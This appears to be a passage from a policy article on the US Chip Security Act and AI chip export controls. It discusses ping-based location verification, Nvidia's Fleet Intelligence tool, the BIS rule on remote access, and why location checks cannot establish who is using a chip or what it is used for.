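Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms", which might include regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

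The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law passed to require a mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had diverted a chip. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure. The options include ping-based verification and "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

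Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners might have time to prepare. The Supermicro case supports this, since workers would have found it much harder to set out the replicas for an unannounced audit.

The bill also seems to accept weaker evidence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include companies' own statements about where their chips are. If Commerce accepted those statements alone, the law would add little to what Supermicro already had from Company-1.

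In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so supporters of smaller measures often try to attach them to it. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

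A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They do not say which tracking methods would meet the requirements, though the choice of method matters more than the general duty to track. The House had not voted on the bill when they wrote, but could do so that week.

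### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of his account.

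Foster supports the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later actions make the account more believable. On 30 November, the company said it would require non-US neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out its chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

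Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that BIS can use the records in its audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence measures communication delays, which would make it a form of ping-based verification.

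This suggests that the basic technology works, at least for customers who cooperate. Smugglers would be a harder test. The requirement may also miss some of them, because it applies to companies that rent out chips, and Company-1 allegedly claimed to be buying servers for its own use.

The industry association was right that the method is largely untested against determined opponents, but that is a reason to test it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the stronger claim that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated data centres. But export officials don't need continuous tracking, because one fast, correctly signed reply a week would be enough to show that a chip had probably stayed where it should be.

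Businesses also worry about the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that extra rules in Southeast Asia could end up "vilifying an entire region". He meant mainly new licence requirements, and he welcomed Fleet Intelligence if using it would help his customers get approval.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, similarly argues that without location checks, BIS has to choose between blocking many legitimate sales and allowing more smuggling. The group says BIS could approve more sales if it could check chips after export. It also says the method protects privacy. That is fair for location, since a delay reveals only a rough distance, but a register that combined those distances with owners' names would be more sensitive.

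### Who is using the chip?

A chip can stay in an approved data centre while a company in China uses it over the internet. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). All of those chips could respond to a nearby server within 3 ms, so a location check based on response time would not detect the remote use.

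Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases.

The US government has therefore begun to regulate remote use separately. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, should prevent companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent company there. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users. Chris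 McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access.

The new rule depends on the customer's identity and ownership, which no measurement of the chip can reveal. The data centre has to ask the customer, who can lie. Even the user's location would not show who owns the customer, because an employee in Singapore may work for a Chinese parent company and an employee in Shanghai may work for an American one.

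Avellar divides the problem into checks on location, on users and on use. To check users, exporters can search company filings for hidden owners, but Avellar notes that this can screen buyers before a sale and cannot monitor what happens later. To check use, they can compare the customer's declaration with public information about its business. A furniture importer that wanted 8,000 AI chips would stand out, but a new AI company would not, even if a Chinese laboratory were secretly paying its bills.

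Location checks do limit how large some lies can be. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and all of them answer from the right place. They can provide at most 240,000 chip-hours of computing a day. The operator reports that a local AI company used 200,000 and a film studio used the other 40,000. A claimed total of 300,000 would be impossible. But the AI company could pass half of its share to a laboratory in Beijing, a fraud like the mango farm's, and the total would still be 240,000.

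| Claim | What can check it | What still rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is not in China | A fast, signed reply | Little, if the key and servers are secure |
| The data centre is running its chips | Bills from the electricity supplier | How hard each chip is working |
| The customer is a local company | Company filings and payment records | Whether it is acting for somebody else |
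| The customer used 200,000 chip-hours | The number of chips sets a maximum | How the operator divided the time among customers |
| The customer was training a medical model | Its line of business | What the computation was for |

Attestation might help with the last claim, because a device can sign a statement about the software it is running as well as its identity. An inspector could then confirm that a customer had used an approved program. But a program that trains a model to find tumours in X-rays can be almost identical to one that trains a model to find vehicles in satellite images. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to either see the customer's data, which the customer may have good commercial reasons to keep secret, or accept the customer's description of it.
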